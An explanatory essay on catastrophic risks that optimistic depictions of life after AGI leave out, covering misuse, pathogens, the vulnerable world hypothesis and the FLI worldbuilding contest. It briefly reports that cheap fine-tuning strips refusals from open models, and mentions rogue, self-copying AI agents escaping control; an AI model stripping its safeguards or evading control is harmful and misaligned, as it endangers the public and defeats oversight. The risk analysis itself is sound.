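# Catastrophic risks that optimistic depictions of life after AGI leave out

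## Dangers that remain after AI goes well

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all of that work. Neither term has a settled test. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures it with tests that psychologists use on people. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society, in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), pointed out that neither had named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists.

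Writers have imagined life after AGI for decades, and many have imagined it going well. A depiction here means any published description of that life, whether an essay, scenario, contest entry or work of fiction. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagined AI preventing nearly all infectious disease and perhaps doubling the human lifespan. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what people would live for once technology had solved their practical problems. The physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) describes about a dozen possible outcomes, some with an AI as protector or gatekeeper. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, ran a contest for hopeful and plausible accounts of the year 2045. Iain M. Banks's Culture novels depict a society without material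 want, run by benevolent superintelligent AIs called Minds.

Scenarios tend to specify dates and actors more exactly. Rodriguez and Cox summarise *AI 2027* (2025) as ending in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Its sequel, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree to hold back, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040.

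The hopeful depictions mostly assume that alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people actually want, has succeeded and made the leading systems safe. Residual risk is the danger of catastrophe that remains in a depicted world once its leading AI systems are safe.

### How danger outlives a safe AI

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) is a darker companion to his 2024 essay. He asks the reader to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. A national security adviser would first want to know whether they were hostile. Even if they were not, and simply followed instructions, they would be "a country of mercenaries" that terrorists, like anyone else, could try to hire. Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind likewise list misuse as an area of risk separate from misalignment.

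The natural safeguard is to train AI models to refuse requests to help kill people, and several large AI companies do this. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) doubts that such refusals can be maintained worldwide. Militaries and many open-source groups are unlikely to accept a model that withholds dangerous knowledge, so different developers will set different limits. Extra training can also remove refusals cheaply. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of such training made a freely available model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent.

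That kind of tampering requires the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Some developers publish theirs, and thieves may steal the rest. Any model skilled enough to help someone start a plague is a danger, even if it reaches that level two years after the leading model. A depiction that shows only that the leading AI is safe therefore doesn't rule out this danger, which depends on the least guarded model that is skilled enough.

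States are a different case, because a government that owns an AI does not have to trick it. Amodei worries "substantially more" about established powers using AI to seize or hold power than about lone killers. Samuel Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* (2024), a survey for the Center on Long-Term Risk, takes seriously the decent objection that a weapon that might kill everyone, including its owner, is no use for winning wars, and that states have mostly been reluctant to use indiscriminate weapons. Martin responds that the Soviet Union kept up a biological weapons programme for years despite its doubtful military value. This shows that governments will build such weapons, but it is much weaker evidence that they would use them.

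Scientific research is another source of danger. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of molecular biology, but it also helped lead to nuclear weapons. Nielsen argues that nobody could have had those benefits without the weapons, because a deep understanding of nature makes both possible. A superintelligence that speeds up science will therefore speed up the discovery of weapons as well as cures, even if everyone involved means well. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may hold a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

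Nielsen thinks the best sceptical reply is that people will notice smaller problems along the way and deal with them, as they usually have, and that this time they will have superintelligence to help. He grants that for every technology like asbestos or leaded petrol, this approach has worked for thousands of others. But he worries that while institutions adapt when trouble arrives gradually, it sometimes arrives suddenly. The atomic bomb surprised even Admiral William Leahy, who had assured President Truman, "as an expert in explosives", that it would never go off.

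### Ability and motive

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000), co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned that new technologies could let individuals cause mass destruction. He observed that the great weapons of the twentieth century needed rare materials, protected information or large facilities. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would need none of these: "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." Joy called the result knowledge-enabled mass destruction. What these technologies produce could also copy itself, whereas a bomb explodes only once. A bomb from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, had badly injured one of Joy's friends, and Joy remarked in passing that the world was lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

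Amodei's restatement turns that remark into an argument:

- Killing on a huge scale takes both the ability and the wish to do it.
- The two seldom meet in one person. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a disciplined temperament, a promising career and a lot to lose.
- The disturbed loner who does want to kill strangers usually lacks the skill and the discipline.
- An AI that can walk an average person through the work, step by step over weeks or months, lends the loner the skill of the virologist.
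- So the rarity of such attacks in the past is no guide to how rare they will be afterwards.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 10,000 people could release a plague and one in ten million of them would want to. The expected number of attackers would be 0.001. If all eight billion people could release one, and the general public were ten times as likely to want to, the expected number would be 8,000. Amodei stresses the change in who has the ability, but that contributes only a factor of ten to the increase, while the larger number of able people contributes a factor of 800,000. The argument would therefore hold even if experts were as likely as anyone else to want to release a plague.

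The historical cases fit the second step fairly well, with exceptions. Kaczynski evaded the FBI for nearly twenty years. Bruce Ivins, who seems to have carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001, was a biodefence researcher, the sort of person who is supposed to have too much to lose. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, many of them educated and some with technical expertise. It released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed 14 people, far short of the apocalypse its leaders wanted. Nielsen mentions the cult because sceptics often doubt that anyone wants the end of the world.

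Amodei says the best objection is one he has rarely seen anyone else make. Even if a model might be able to help someone release a plague, perhaps hardly anyone would use it that way. A plague may well infect the person who releases it, is hard to aim at anyone in particular, and doesn't suit the military-style fantasies of many violent people. The work would also take months, and most disturbed individuals may not have the patience. This adds a third factor to the invented calculation above. If only one in a thousand of the 8,000 would go through with it, eight are left.

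Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection to rely on". Motives change, and organised terrorists are patient, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were. Advances in biology may make attacks more selective, which would remove one of the deterrents, and even a very rare motive has to turn up only once. Amodei would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes possible, but he is concerned about the total risk across millions of people and several years. His point about organised groups seems the strongest, since it doesn't depend on guessing at the psychology of loners. But the danger from individuals depends heavily on the third factor, and Amodei doesn't put a number on it.

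The ability half of the argument can also be disputed. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, notes that cyberattacks are commonplace while biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear attacks are very rare. He says this is because the rare kinds require materials, manufacturing and a means of distribution, all of which an attacker has to get without anyone noticing. On this view, Joy was too quick to claim that "knowledge alone" is enough, and events since 2000 have so far supported Barak.

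Two things weaken the reassurance. Barak himself thinks information matters most for biological weapons, because many bad actors could get the materials and equipment. The physical bottleneck would also be looser than it is today in any depicted world with cheap robots and automated laboratories. Amodei's definition of powerful AI already includes the ability to order materials, direct experiments and control laboratory equipment through a computer.

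### The threats

**Pathogens** worry Amodei most, because they can kill on a very large scale and spread by themselves, while the defence has to be organised. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Mirror life is a more distant danger. These would be bacteria built from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules, and the immune systems and enzymes of existing organisms might fail to recognise them. Scientists who warned against mirror life in 2024 thought such bacteria might be possible within one to a few decades. In the worst case, they could crowd out much of life on Earth.

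**Cyberattack** is the threat that already exists. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real operations. Amodei and Barak both think defenders have a better chance here than against other threats, and Amodei expects cyberattacks to kill far fewer people than biological attacks could. The worst effects would probably be indirect, through failing infrastructure or interference with nuclear deterrence, which concerns Martin.

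**Rogue or stolen AI** covers two failures. A rogue AI acts outside the control of any person or institution responsible for it. One developer's success at alignment doesn't prevent another's failure, and Amodei says he worries about the least responsible companies. Martin adds that self-copying software agents could be very hard to eliminate if even a few survived on infected machines. A stolen AI may work properly while serving whoever stole it.

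**Autonomous weapons** are drones and other arms that choose and attack targets without a human operator. Tyrants have always needed soldiers, who sometimes refuse orders. Amodei fears there could be too few "fingers on the button", with a handful of people commanding a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Martin considers how cheap autonomous weapons would give small groups a power that only states used to have.

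**Technologies not yet known** could include weapons that nobody has thought of yet, and a depiction set in 2045 or later has to allow for them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse list new weapons of mass destruction among the "grand challenges" that a burst of AI-driven research would bring, and argue that preparing for AGI therefore means more than alignment. Nielsen suggests one possibility, a nuclear weapon so simple that only the scarcity of its material prevents people from building it.

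Martin's survey gives a wider view. It sorts eight military technologies by how soon AI might make them dangerous:

| When | Technologies |
|---|---|
| Near term | Biological weapons; cyberattacks |
| Intermediate (more than five years from 2024) | Autonomous drones; automated strategic command; faster weapons research |
| Long term | Advanced nuclear arms; nanoweapons; orbital weapons |

The survey also covers catastrophes that are not caused by a single weapon. These include permanent tyranny and the decay of society, for example through mass unemployment or the collapse of interlinked automated systems. Barak likewise guesses that if the arrival of AGI goes badly, it will be a "hot mess" with no single cause.

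Martin thinks war is the largest threat overall, though mass terror using widely available weapons may be comparable. Martin rates one war scenario, in which the United States and China fight over Taiwan with weapons worse than nuclear ones, 4 out of 10 for plausibility and 9 for severity. Another, an accidental nuclear war set off by a faulty AI monitoring system, gets 5 and 7. Martin says these scores are first impressions rather than rigorous analysis.

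Misuse is the main danger only if AI is strong enough to produce terrible weapons and still does what its owners ask. Martin suspects that AI able to make fundamental breakthroughs might already be strong enough for misalignment to be the bigger problem. That is a fair reason for forecasters to worry less about misuse and more about control, but it doesn't justify leaving misuse out of hopeful depictions, which already assume that the control problem is solved.

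Measures to prevent catastrophe can also do harm. In a scenario Martin calls "Freedom in Security", Western countries form an alliance after near misses with rogue AI and terrorism, to prevent worse. They build up surveillance as an emergency measure, for reasons sound at the time, and it becomes permanent.

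## The vulnerable world hypothesis as a test for imagined futures

In 1945, after atomic bombs had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the philosopher Bertrand Russell spoke in the House of Lords about what such weapons meant for the future of humanity. *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, treats the speech as an early version of an idea that nobody had yet defined precisely. Bostrom defined it in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may hold a black one. His definitions help show what a hopeful depiction has left unprotected.

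Most of the inventions drawn from Bostrom's urn so far have been white balls, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. Bostrom attributes the absence of a black ball to luck, since nobody has been especially careful, and notes that people can't put a ball back. He illustrates what a black ball might be like by changing one fact of physics. After Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, building a bomb from it turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that it had required only a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass.

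In the scenario Bostrom calls "easy nukes", people can make nuclear bombs from common materials such as glass and batteries. Szilard could have begged other physicists to keep quiet, but to persuade them he would have had to tell them why. A government could have closed the physics departments, but some of the expelled students would eventually have guessed the reason. It could have confiscated glass and batteries, but people would have hidden batteries, and broken glass would have been easy to find. Extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed one city after another.

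### What the hypothesis claims

The vulnerable world hypothesis generalises from that story. If technological development goes on, people will at some point have capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely". The exception is a civilization that has moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition, which is roughly the world as it is now. It has three features:

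- **Limited preventive policing.** Preventive policing means stopping a destructive act before it happens. No state can do this so reliably that a small group would find it virtually impossible to do something that nearly everyone abhors.
- **Limited global governance.** States have no dependable way to solve problems that require them all to cooperate, least of all when vital security interests are at stake.
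- **Diverse motives.** The world contains a great many actors, many of them largely self-interested. A few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves.

Bostrom also sets a threshold for "devastation". At least 15 per cent of the world's people must die, or world output must fall by more than half for over a decade. Fifteen per cent is now about 1.2 billion people, and as a share of humanity it is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu. The Great Depression cut world output by an estimated 15 per cent or less. Bostrom deliberately sets the threshold below extinction because he wants a loss just bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies. Someone who distrusts state surveillance might still accept more of it if the alternative were the occasional destruction of a whole region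 of the world.

The hypothesis is conditional and doesn't imply that civilization is doomed. Bostrom leaves open whether it is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He also says a vulnerability could close again once protective technology makes the danger affordable to contain.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

"Easy nukes" is Bostrom's example of a **Type-1** vulnerability, in which mass destruction becomes too easy for individuals or small groups. The threshold for "too easy" depends on how much damage one attack does. If five semi-skilled people need a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably escape destruction. But if the same group could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, Bostrom expects civilization to last only a few years.

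In a **Type-2a** vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do it, even if they aren't fanatics. Bostrom's example, "safe first strike", is an altered version of the Cold War. In the real Cold War, both superpowers could retaliate after an attack, largely because neither could find all the other's missile submarines. If tracking submarines had been easy and detecting launches very hard, whichever side struck first would have come through fairly well, and fear of being second could have started a war. Bostrom notes that a race to build superintelligence could have the same structure, if a leading developer had to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

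In a **Type-2b** vulnerability, many actors each have a reason to do a small amount of harm, and civilization is devastated by the combined effect, though no single actor could do much damage. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming", in which the climate is so sensitive that temperatures rise by 15 or 20°C. He also imagines an action that saves each person some fraction of a year's income but ruins civilization if half of humanity takes it. He suspects that half of humanity would take it to save less than 1 per cent. Samuel Martin's scenario, in which mass unemployment causes society to decay, would fit this type if each firm gained a little by replacing its staff.

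**Type-0** is devastation by accident. In "surprising strangelets", a physics experiment sets off a process that converts the whole planet into an exotic form of matter. Physicists have analysed this and found the chance negligible, but analyses can contain mistakes. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American bomb test in 1954, expected 6 megatons and got 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. Earlier calculations of whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere were correct.

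Bostrom reserves Type-0 for cases in which the people in charge would have gone ahead even if they had all cooperated. If the Manhattan Project's leaders had known of a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere, and had tested the bomb anyway for fear that Hitler would get one first, that would count as Type-2a, because rivalry drove the decision. A world government could end such a rivalry, but it would do much less to prevent an honest miscalculation.

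### Four ways to stabilise such a world

Bostrom lists four possible responses:

1. Restrict technological development.
2. Change people's motives, so that the world no longer holds a large population with the usual human range of them.
3. Establish extremely effective preventive policing.
4. Establish effective global governance.

Bostrom expects little from the first two. Halting technology altogether would mean ending invention everywhere, which he would consider an existential catastrophe in itself. A selective version, which he calls differential technological development, slows dangerous technologies and speeds up protective ones. He would discourage work on enriching uranium by laser, for instance, because slightly cheaper nuclear power doesn't justify making nuclear weapons easier to build. This approach can delay the danger, but it can't solve a problem in which destruction has a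 permanent advantage.

Changing actors' motives looks more promising when only a few actors matter. The "safe first strike" scenario would be much less alarming if the two superpowers felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Against a Type-1 danger, though, the number of actors willing to cause destruction might have to fall to zero.

The remaining two responses are policing and governance. Policing addresses Type-1, and Bostrom illustrates it with a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a camera. Governance addresses Type-2a, where even perfect surveillance at home would not reduce a state's temptation to strike first. Some dangers require both, because a government might refuse to police its own citizens closely enough. Bostrom thinks the two together would stabilise most vulnerabilities. Type-0 would remain, since a well-policed and well-governed world could still run a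 fatal experiment without knowing the danger.

Bostrom also doubts that the world could wait for a clear warning and then act. The danger of nuclear war was widely recognized for decades, yet the superpowers managed only limited disarmament. If the warning is a published biological discovery, an attack could follow within days or even hours, while a surveillance system would take years to build.

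### The arithmetic of a few destroyers

Amodei's argument about ability and motive turns on how many people have both. The danger also depends on how often they try and how often they fail. Suppose a million people are able to attempt a devastating attack, one in a million of them tries in any given year, and one attempt in ten succeeds. The expected number of catastrophes is

1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 × 0.1 = 0.1 per year,

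or one a decade on average. If the attempts are independent and the rate stays steady, the chance of at least one catastrophe within *t* years is 1 − e^(−0.1*t*). That passes one half after about seven years.

These figures are invented, but changing one at a time shows how the result moves:

| People able | Share who try each year | Success rate | Catastrophes per year | Even odds of one within |
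|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 10% | 0.1 | 7 years |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 10% | 0.001 | 690 years |
| 100 million | 1 in 1 million | 10% | 10 | 25 days |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 10% | 0.001 | 690 years |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1% | 0.01 | 69 years |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 50% | 0.5 | 17 months |

Because the three factors multiply, a tenfold cut in any of them has the same effect, but some are easier to change than others. An AI that teaches laboratory skills could raise the first factor a hundredfold in a few years, and it is hard to think of anything that would make people a hundred times less murderous in that time. Most of the reduction in risk would therefore have to come from lowering the success rate through policing and defence.

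*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) replaces the first factor with a real count. From 2008 through 2015, about 180,000 people each wrote five or more scientific articles with "genetic techniques" as a major keyword. If each of them had a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a civilization-ending plague, civilization's median lifespan would be 3.8 years. If creating one also took so much money that only 2,755 organisations could do it, the median would rise to 251 years. An earlier model by Sotos, in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), also uses publication data and gives a median of decades to centuries, even with optimistic assumptions about psychology.

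The 3.8-year figure seems too pessimistic. Eleven years have passed since the end of 2015 without such a plague, and if the figure were right, the chance of that happening would have been only about 14 per cent. The weakest assumption is probably that anyone who publishes regularly on genetic techniques could create such a plague, though capable AI would make that assumption more realistic.

Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. This is consistent with the table, even though halving the residual halves the yearly rate in the formula. At 0.1 catastrophes a year, the chance of at least one within a century is more than 99.9 per cent, and at 0.05 a year it is still more than 99 per cent. Halving the rate lengthens the median wait for the first catastrophe by only about seven years.

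Halving the number of willing people would change the ending only if that number were just above the number needed for devastation. Bostrom doesn't know the second number, so he spreads his uncertainty evenly over several orders of magnitude. A factor of two is about 0.3 orders of magnitude, which is 10 per cent of a range spanning three orders of magnitude and 5 per cent of a range spanning six.

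The formula also leaves out what people learn from events. Bostrom expects the first attack of a new kind to give many people the idea, which would raise the second factor. The attack would presumably also frighten governments into lowering the third, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

### Recipes for ruin

Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, concentrates on Type-1 vulnerabilities. A "recipe for ruin" is a simple, cheap set of instructions that an individual or small group with ordinary education and means could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today. Nielsen thinks people will probably discover some if research continues under present institutions, and that superintelligence would make this happen sooner. He admits that this is largely an intuition, and that people trained in physics or chemistry tend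 to share it more than economists do.

*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) gives some of the reasons behind the intuition. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars, yet the energy in a one-kiloton explosion is worth only about $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices. Energy is not what makes nuclear weapons expensive, so its price doesn't make "easy nukes" an absurd idea.

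Nielsen also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium, each grain sealed in a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames, so the inhabitants would never have seen a fire and would have no reason to expect one. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide. A little oxygen and a strong enough spark might ignite the sand, and the fire could spread across the planet. Nielsen has done only basic checks on the chemistry. If it holds, the inhabitants would be living in a vulnerable world, protected only because they don't know how to start the fire.

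He used to think that whether such recipes exist depended only on the laws of physics. He now thinks it also depends on existing defences and the order of discovery. A pathogen that would devastate one population may do nothing to another that is already immune, and intercontinental missiles pose a very different threat in a world that already has an effective missile shield. The same technologies can therefore be survivable if discovered in one order and ruinous in another, so a depiction that lists the marvels of 2045 without saying which came first leaves out something important.

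*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) uses fire as an example of a danger that people have controlled through measures outside the technology itself. Nielsen points out that nobody tries to make matches safe by making them unable to burn buildings. Societies instead pay for fire codes, resistant materials, alarms and fire brigades, which cost the United States more than $300 billion a year as of 2014.

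Some recipes might defeat every such arrangement. Nielsen calls these recipes dominant. His extreme example is a cheap method for making a large black hole on the Earth's surface, which he considers logically possible but implausible. He worries more about self-replicating machines that are easy to make and hard to stop. Probably the only protection against a dominant recipe would be to keep people from discovering it.

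In his latest essay, he also changes Bostrom's question from whether the hypothesis is true to how vulnerable the world is at a given time, which he thinks matters more. In 1900 the great powers could cause mayhem but not extinction. By 1960 they could plausibly threaten humanity's existence, at enormous expense. In 2026, he writes, smaller actors can plausibly use bioengineering to cause world-changing destruction at far lower cost.

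### Objections

Amodei allows that very few people may want to destroy civilization, and Barak's point about materials suggests that those who do will struggle to do it. Existing efforts to prevent such attacks may also work better than people realise. Nielsen himself notes that violence between individuals has fallen over the past four centuries, even though technology has given individuals far more power.

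This is good evidence against any simple rule that more power leads to more destruction. It is weaker evidence about the rarest and worst motives, which could persist even as the average person grew gentler. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to a residual that no punishment would deter. He offers no count to support this, though much depends on it. Even if he is wrong, the Type-2a and Type-2b vulnerabilities remain, because they involve damage done by people with normal motives.

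Technology also protects people, and some defenders of rapid progress use the urn to argue that open and rapid research is the safest policy. They suppose that every black ball has a white one that neutralises it. If people draw one ball at a time, they are safe only when the white ball comes first. If they draw several at once, they also survive when the two come out together. And if the white ball comes second, drawing faster shortens the time they are in danger.

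But a discovery doesn't protect anyone until people have built the defence and put it where it is needed. A plague has to escape only once, while a vaccine has to reach billions of people. Nielsen observes that protection against new threats often moves only as fast as institutions do, and that superintelligence could speed up the discovery of threats a hundredfold without speeding up the institutions. The antidote argument also assumes that every danger has an antidote, and therefore that dominant recipes don't exist.

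Bans also have drawbacks. A rule that slows dangerous biology may slow vaccines too, and the people who obey a ban on cheaper uranium enrichment are likely to be the ones building power stations. Bostrom largely agrees about general bans. The narrower bans he favours would have to target the right research to do any good, and governments have not always been good at telling dangerous research from useful research.

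A deeper worry is that a world state with total surveillance, meant to prevent catastrophe, could cause one. Governments have killed millions of their own citizens, and such a state would face fewer obstacles than any of them did. In a footnote, Bostrom describes regimes that together reach his threshold of devastation by killing their own people, once an AI police force can crush resistance and robots can replace workers. He classes this as a special case of Type-2a, and adds that rulers so secure and so rich would have less reason to do it.

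Many readers have taken the paper as an argument for mass surveillance. After Bostrom gave a TED talk on it, Oxford's student newspaper Cherwell ran the headline *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*. Bostrom told Cherwell that his article "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He said he had observed that a general ability to survive black balls would require both very effective preventive policing, backed by such surveillance, and ways to solve the worst global coordination problems.

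The article supports Bostrom's account, since in it he declines to judge whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. But readers are only partly to blame for the misreading, because he states without qualification in his summary for policymakers that a general defence against inventions of this kind would need real-time surveillance of the whole world.

That statement is less startling because much of it follows from the definitions. An invention creates a Type-1 vulnerability only if it makes devastation extremely likely by default. A new pathogen that masks and vaccines would contain doesn't qualify. If an invention does qualify, ordinary protection has failed by assumption, and almost the only defense left is to stop nearly everyone who tries to cause the devastation. It is still an open question whether any real technology fits the definition.

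That question may never get a clear answer. A long run of harmless inventions can't refute the hypothesis, because the next invention might be the catastrophic one. Nielsen contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear, even with policing and governance as weak as they are now. A cheap device that wiped out humanity would refute that hypothesis, but nobody would survive to observe it. Even then, the disaster wouldn't show that it had been nearly inevitable.

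Some people argue that if a simple recipe for ruin existed, chance would have produced it by now. Nielsen replies that chance covers only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, while people who understand a subject know where to look.

Bostrom concludes that the hypothesis can't be tested in the usual sense, but that it can become more or less plausible as people learn more. This makes it a poor forecast, but matters much less when it is used as a checklist, because an author who describes a safe world has already made a claim about what keeps it safe.

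### Questions for any depiction

Four questions follow from the paper, with some help from its critics.

1. **Does the author name the threat?** "Misuse" is too vague to check. An engineered plague, a first strike and a slow collapse to which everyone contributes have different culprits and need different remedies.
2. **Which of the three features has changed?** Policing, global governance or human motives must differ from today's. If none of them does, the author owes an account of what defence makes attacks fail, and of why it arrived before the weapon.
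3. **Who enforces the change?** Somebody has to run the monitoring or uphold the treaty, including against those who never agreed to it. Nielsen argues that a civilization has to supply safety over and over, so the enforcer must also cope with inventions that nobody had thought of when it took office.
4. **What happens after one failure?** Some dangers forgive mistakes and others do not.

In a hypothetical depiction, a world council has abolished war and AI has cured most diseases. The council protects this world from a "safe first strike", but not from five people who want to release a pathogen, unless it also has some power over what happens inside each country. The cures might help, but only if doctors can develop and deliver a new one faster than a new disease spreads.

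The fourth question is the easiest to forget, and its answer varies greatly between threats. Bostrom points out that in "worse global warming" a few polluters can slip through, and governments can penalise them afterwards. But if a single release of a pathogen can kill billions, one missed attack is enough to cause the catastrophe. Suppose a protective system in the million-person example stopped 99 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The rate of successful attacks would fall from 0.1 to 0.001 a year, which gives even odds of a catastrophe within 690 years. That might be safe enough for a depiction of 2045, but not for a depiction of a civilization that lasts for thousands of years.

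## Futures that leave the dangers out

Many depictions of life after AGI never explain what keeps the world safe. Some authors stipulate that no catastrophe happened, some say that danger is a subject for another essay, and others don't mention danger at all. Leaving it out entirely can give readers the impression that nothing had to be done to prevent a catastrophe, whereas a stipulation at least makes clear that something must have prevented one.

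### A rule against catastrophe

The Future of Life Institute's 2022 contest required every entry to describe the year 2045, at least five years after the arrival of AGI. According to the institute's *Worldbuilding competition* page, the United States, the European Union and China had to be in a steady if uneasy balance, with "no major wars or other global catastrophes" along the way. The competition drew 144 teams from 44 countries.

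Anthony Aguirre, one of the organisers, explained the rule in an interview, *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest* (2022). It ruled out, for example, a nuclear war between the United States and Russia or a "COVID 20 that killed half of humanity". He admitted to some tension between such a powerful technology and a world so much like the present one, and said that resolving it was part of the entrants' job. The institute similarly wrote in its announcement, *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*, that the rules were meant to make people work out exactly how the world might avoid wars and catastrophes.

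Entrants had to answer fourteen questions, most in fewer than 250 words each. Two ask directly about danger, one about how AGI has stayed safe and controlled and the other about how the world has avoided AI arms races and wars. Answers to a third, on changes in how countries govern emerging technologies, could also discuss danger. The others cover topics including wealth, human rights, life expectancy and how people find fulfilment. None of the fourteen asks how the world escaped an engineered plague or a crippling cyberattack, or what stops a private person from causing one. The rule therefore excludes both of Aguirre's examples, but entrants had to explain only the absence of war.

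Entrants also had to supply a timeline from 2022 to 2045, with two events and one figure for each year. The timeline was potentially the most useful part, because it could show whether a defence came before the weapon it had to stop.

A commenter under the institute's announcement worried that the contest would become a tool for self-deception. If somebody had asked for optimistic stories about COVID in January 2020, the commenter argued, people would have written about a virus that was less infectious and less deadly than the real one, with masks that worked better and a public that complied more. Policies based on those stories would have been bad, such as lockdowns harsh enough to do damage but too mild to control the virus. The commenter proposed that entrants start from a realistic future and describe actions that steer it somewhere good. The actions could be extremely difficult, but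 setting the background variables to "easy mode" would be cheating.

Other commenters expected superintelligence to follow AGI within a couple of years and upset every balance of power, so they thought the rules contradicted themselves. One of the organisers replied that rapid change was not guaranteed, and that the contest deliberately varied one thing at a time. This keeps a story intelligible, but an entrant who holds the rest of the world constant may also hold constant how easily a few people can cause mass destruction, which AGI seems likely to change.

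### The winning worlds

The eight winners mostly focus on AGI itself and the politics around it. In *To Light*, which took first prize, an inspection process exposes an AI's dangers before its release. Inspectors find the part of the system that asks and answers questions internally, ask it their own questions and hope for truthful answers. The entry's creator admits not knowing how safe it is to assume that an AI's knowledge would be legible enough for this.

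In *To Light*, the winning entry, a superintelligent AI also designs a fungus that lives inside people's bodies and improves their health and intelligence, according to *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) by Jackson Wagner, another contestant. The entry's creator mentions in a comment on Wagner's post that the fungus first spread through illegal distribution, so the law in this world failed to keep an engineered organism from reaching people. If the organism had been a pathogen instead, inspecting AI systems before their release would not have helped once it was being distributed.

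In Wagner's own entry, also a winner, governments adopt prediction markets, in which people bet on the outcomes of policies, along with new voting systems and AI tools for research. They become wise enough to recognise the threat of misaligned AI and coordinate against it. Wagner cites the fumbled response to viral pandemics as evidence that civilization isn't ready for powerful AI. Better governments would presumably handle pandemics better too, but the plan he describes is for alignment. He later conceded, under the contest announcement, that he was in some respects playing on easy mode.

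*Hall of Mirrors*, a third-prize winner, is more pessimistic about people. The hosts of the Future of Life Institute's podcast describe its world as one where developers test AGI cautiously and hold it back, while narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular kinds of task, remakes everything else. But a narrow system that is very good at biology could be dangerous without being general. The states in this world are also losing their capacity to govern, so they would probably be worse than today's states at preventive policing.

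A Kenyan team imagined digital nations that replace today's political divisions. The AGIs in its scenario are digital people designed to be averse to improving themselves or limited in how fast they can think. These restrictions directly address runaway AI but do less about humans with bad intentions. It also isn't obvious which nation would police someone whose citizenship doesn't depend on where they live.

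A team with members from the University of Bristol imagined AGIs that are large, expensive and heavily regulated, so the public consults them only in particular settings, rather like oracles. This would hinder misuse as well as loss of control, because a would-be attacker couldn't run such a system at home. But it works only while AGI stays expensive, which the team assumed it would. *Core Central*, which won a second prize for a joint team from two Cambridge research centres, relies on a single powerful AI.

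### Danger as a subject for another essay

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei says openly that he is describing a world with powerful AI "if everything goes right". He mentions misaligned AI only in brackets, noting that it would bring the discussion back to risks. He was aware of those risks and explains that he and Anthropic usually talk about them. He also thanks Kevin Esvelt, the biologist whose warnings about pandemic agents Nielsen cites, for reviewing a draft.

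In his essay "Machines of Loving Grace," Amodei expects reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all "natural" infectious disease. The word "natural" excludes diseases that people create on purpose, so a reader who misses it will think he predicted much more than he did.

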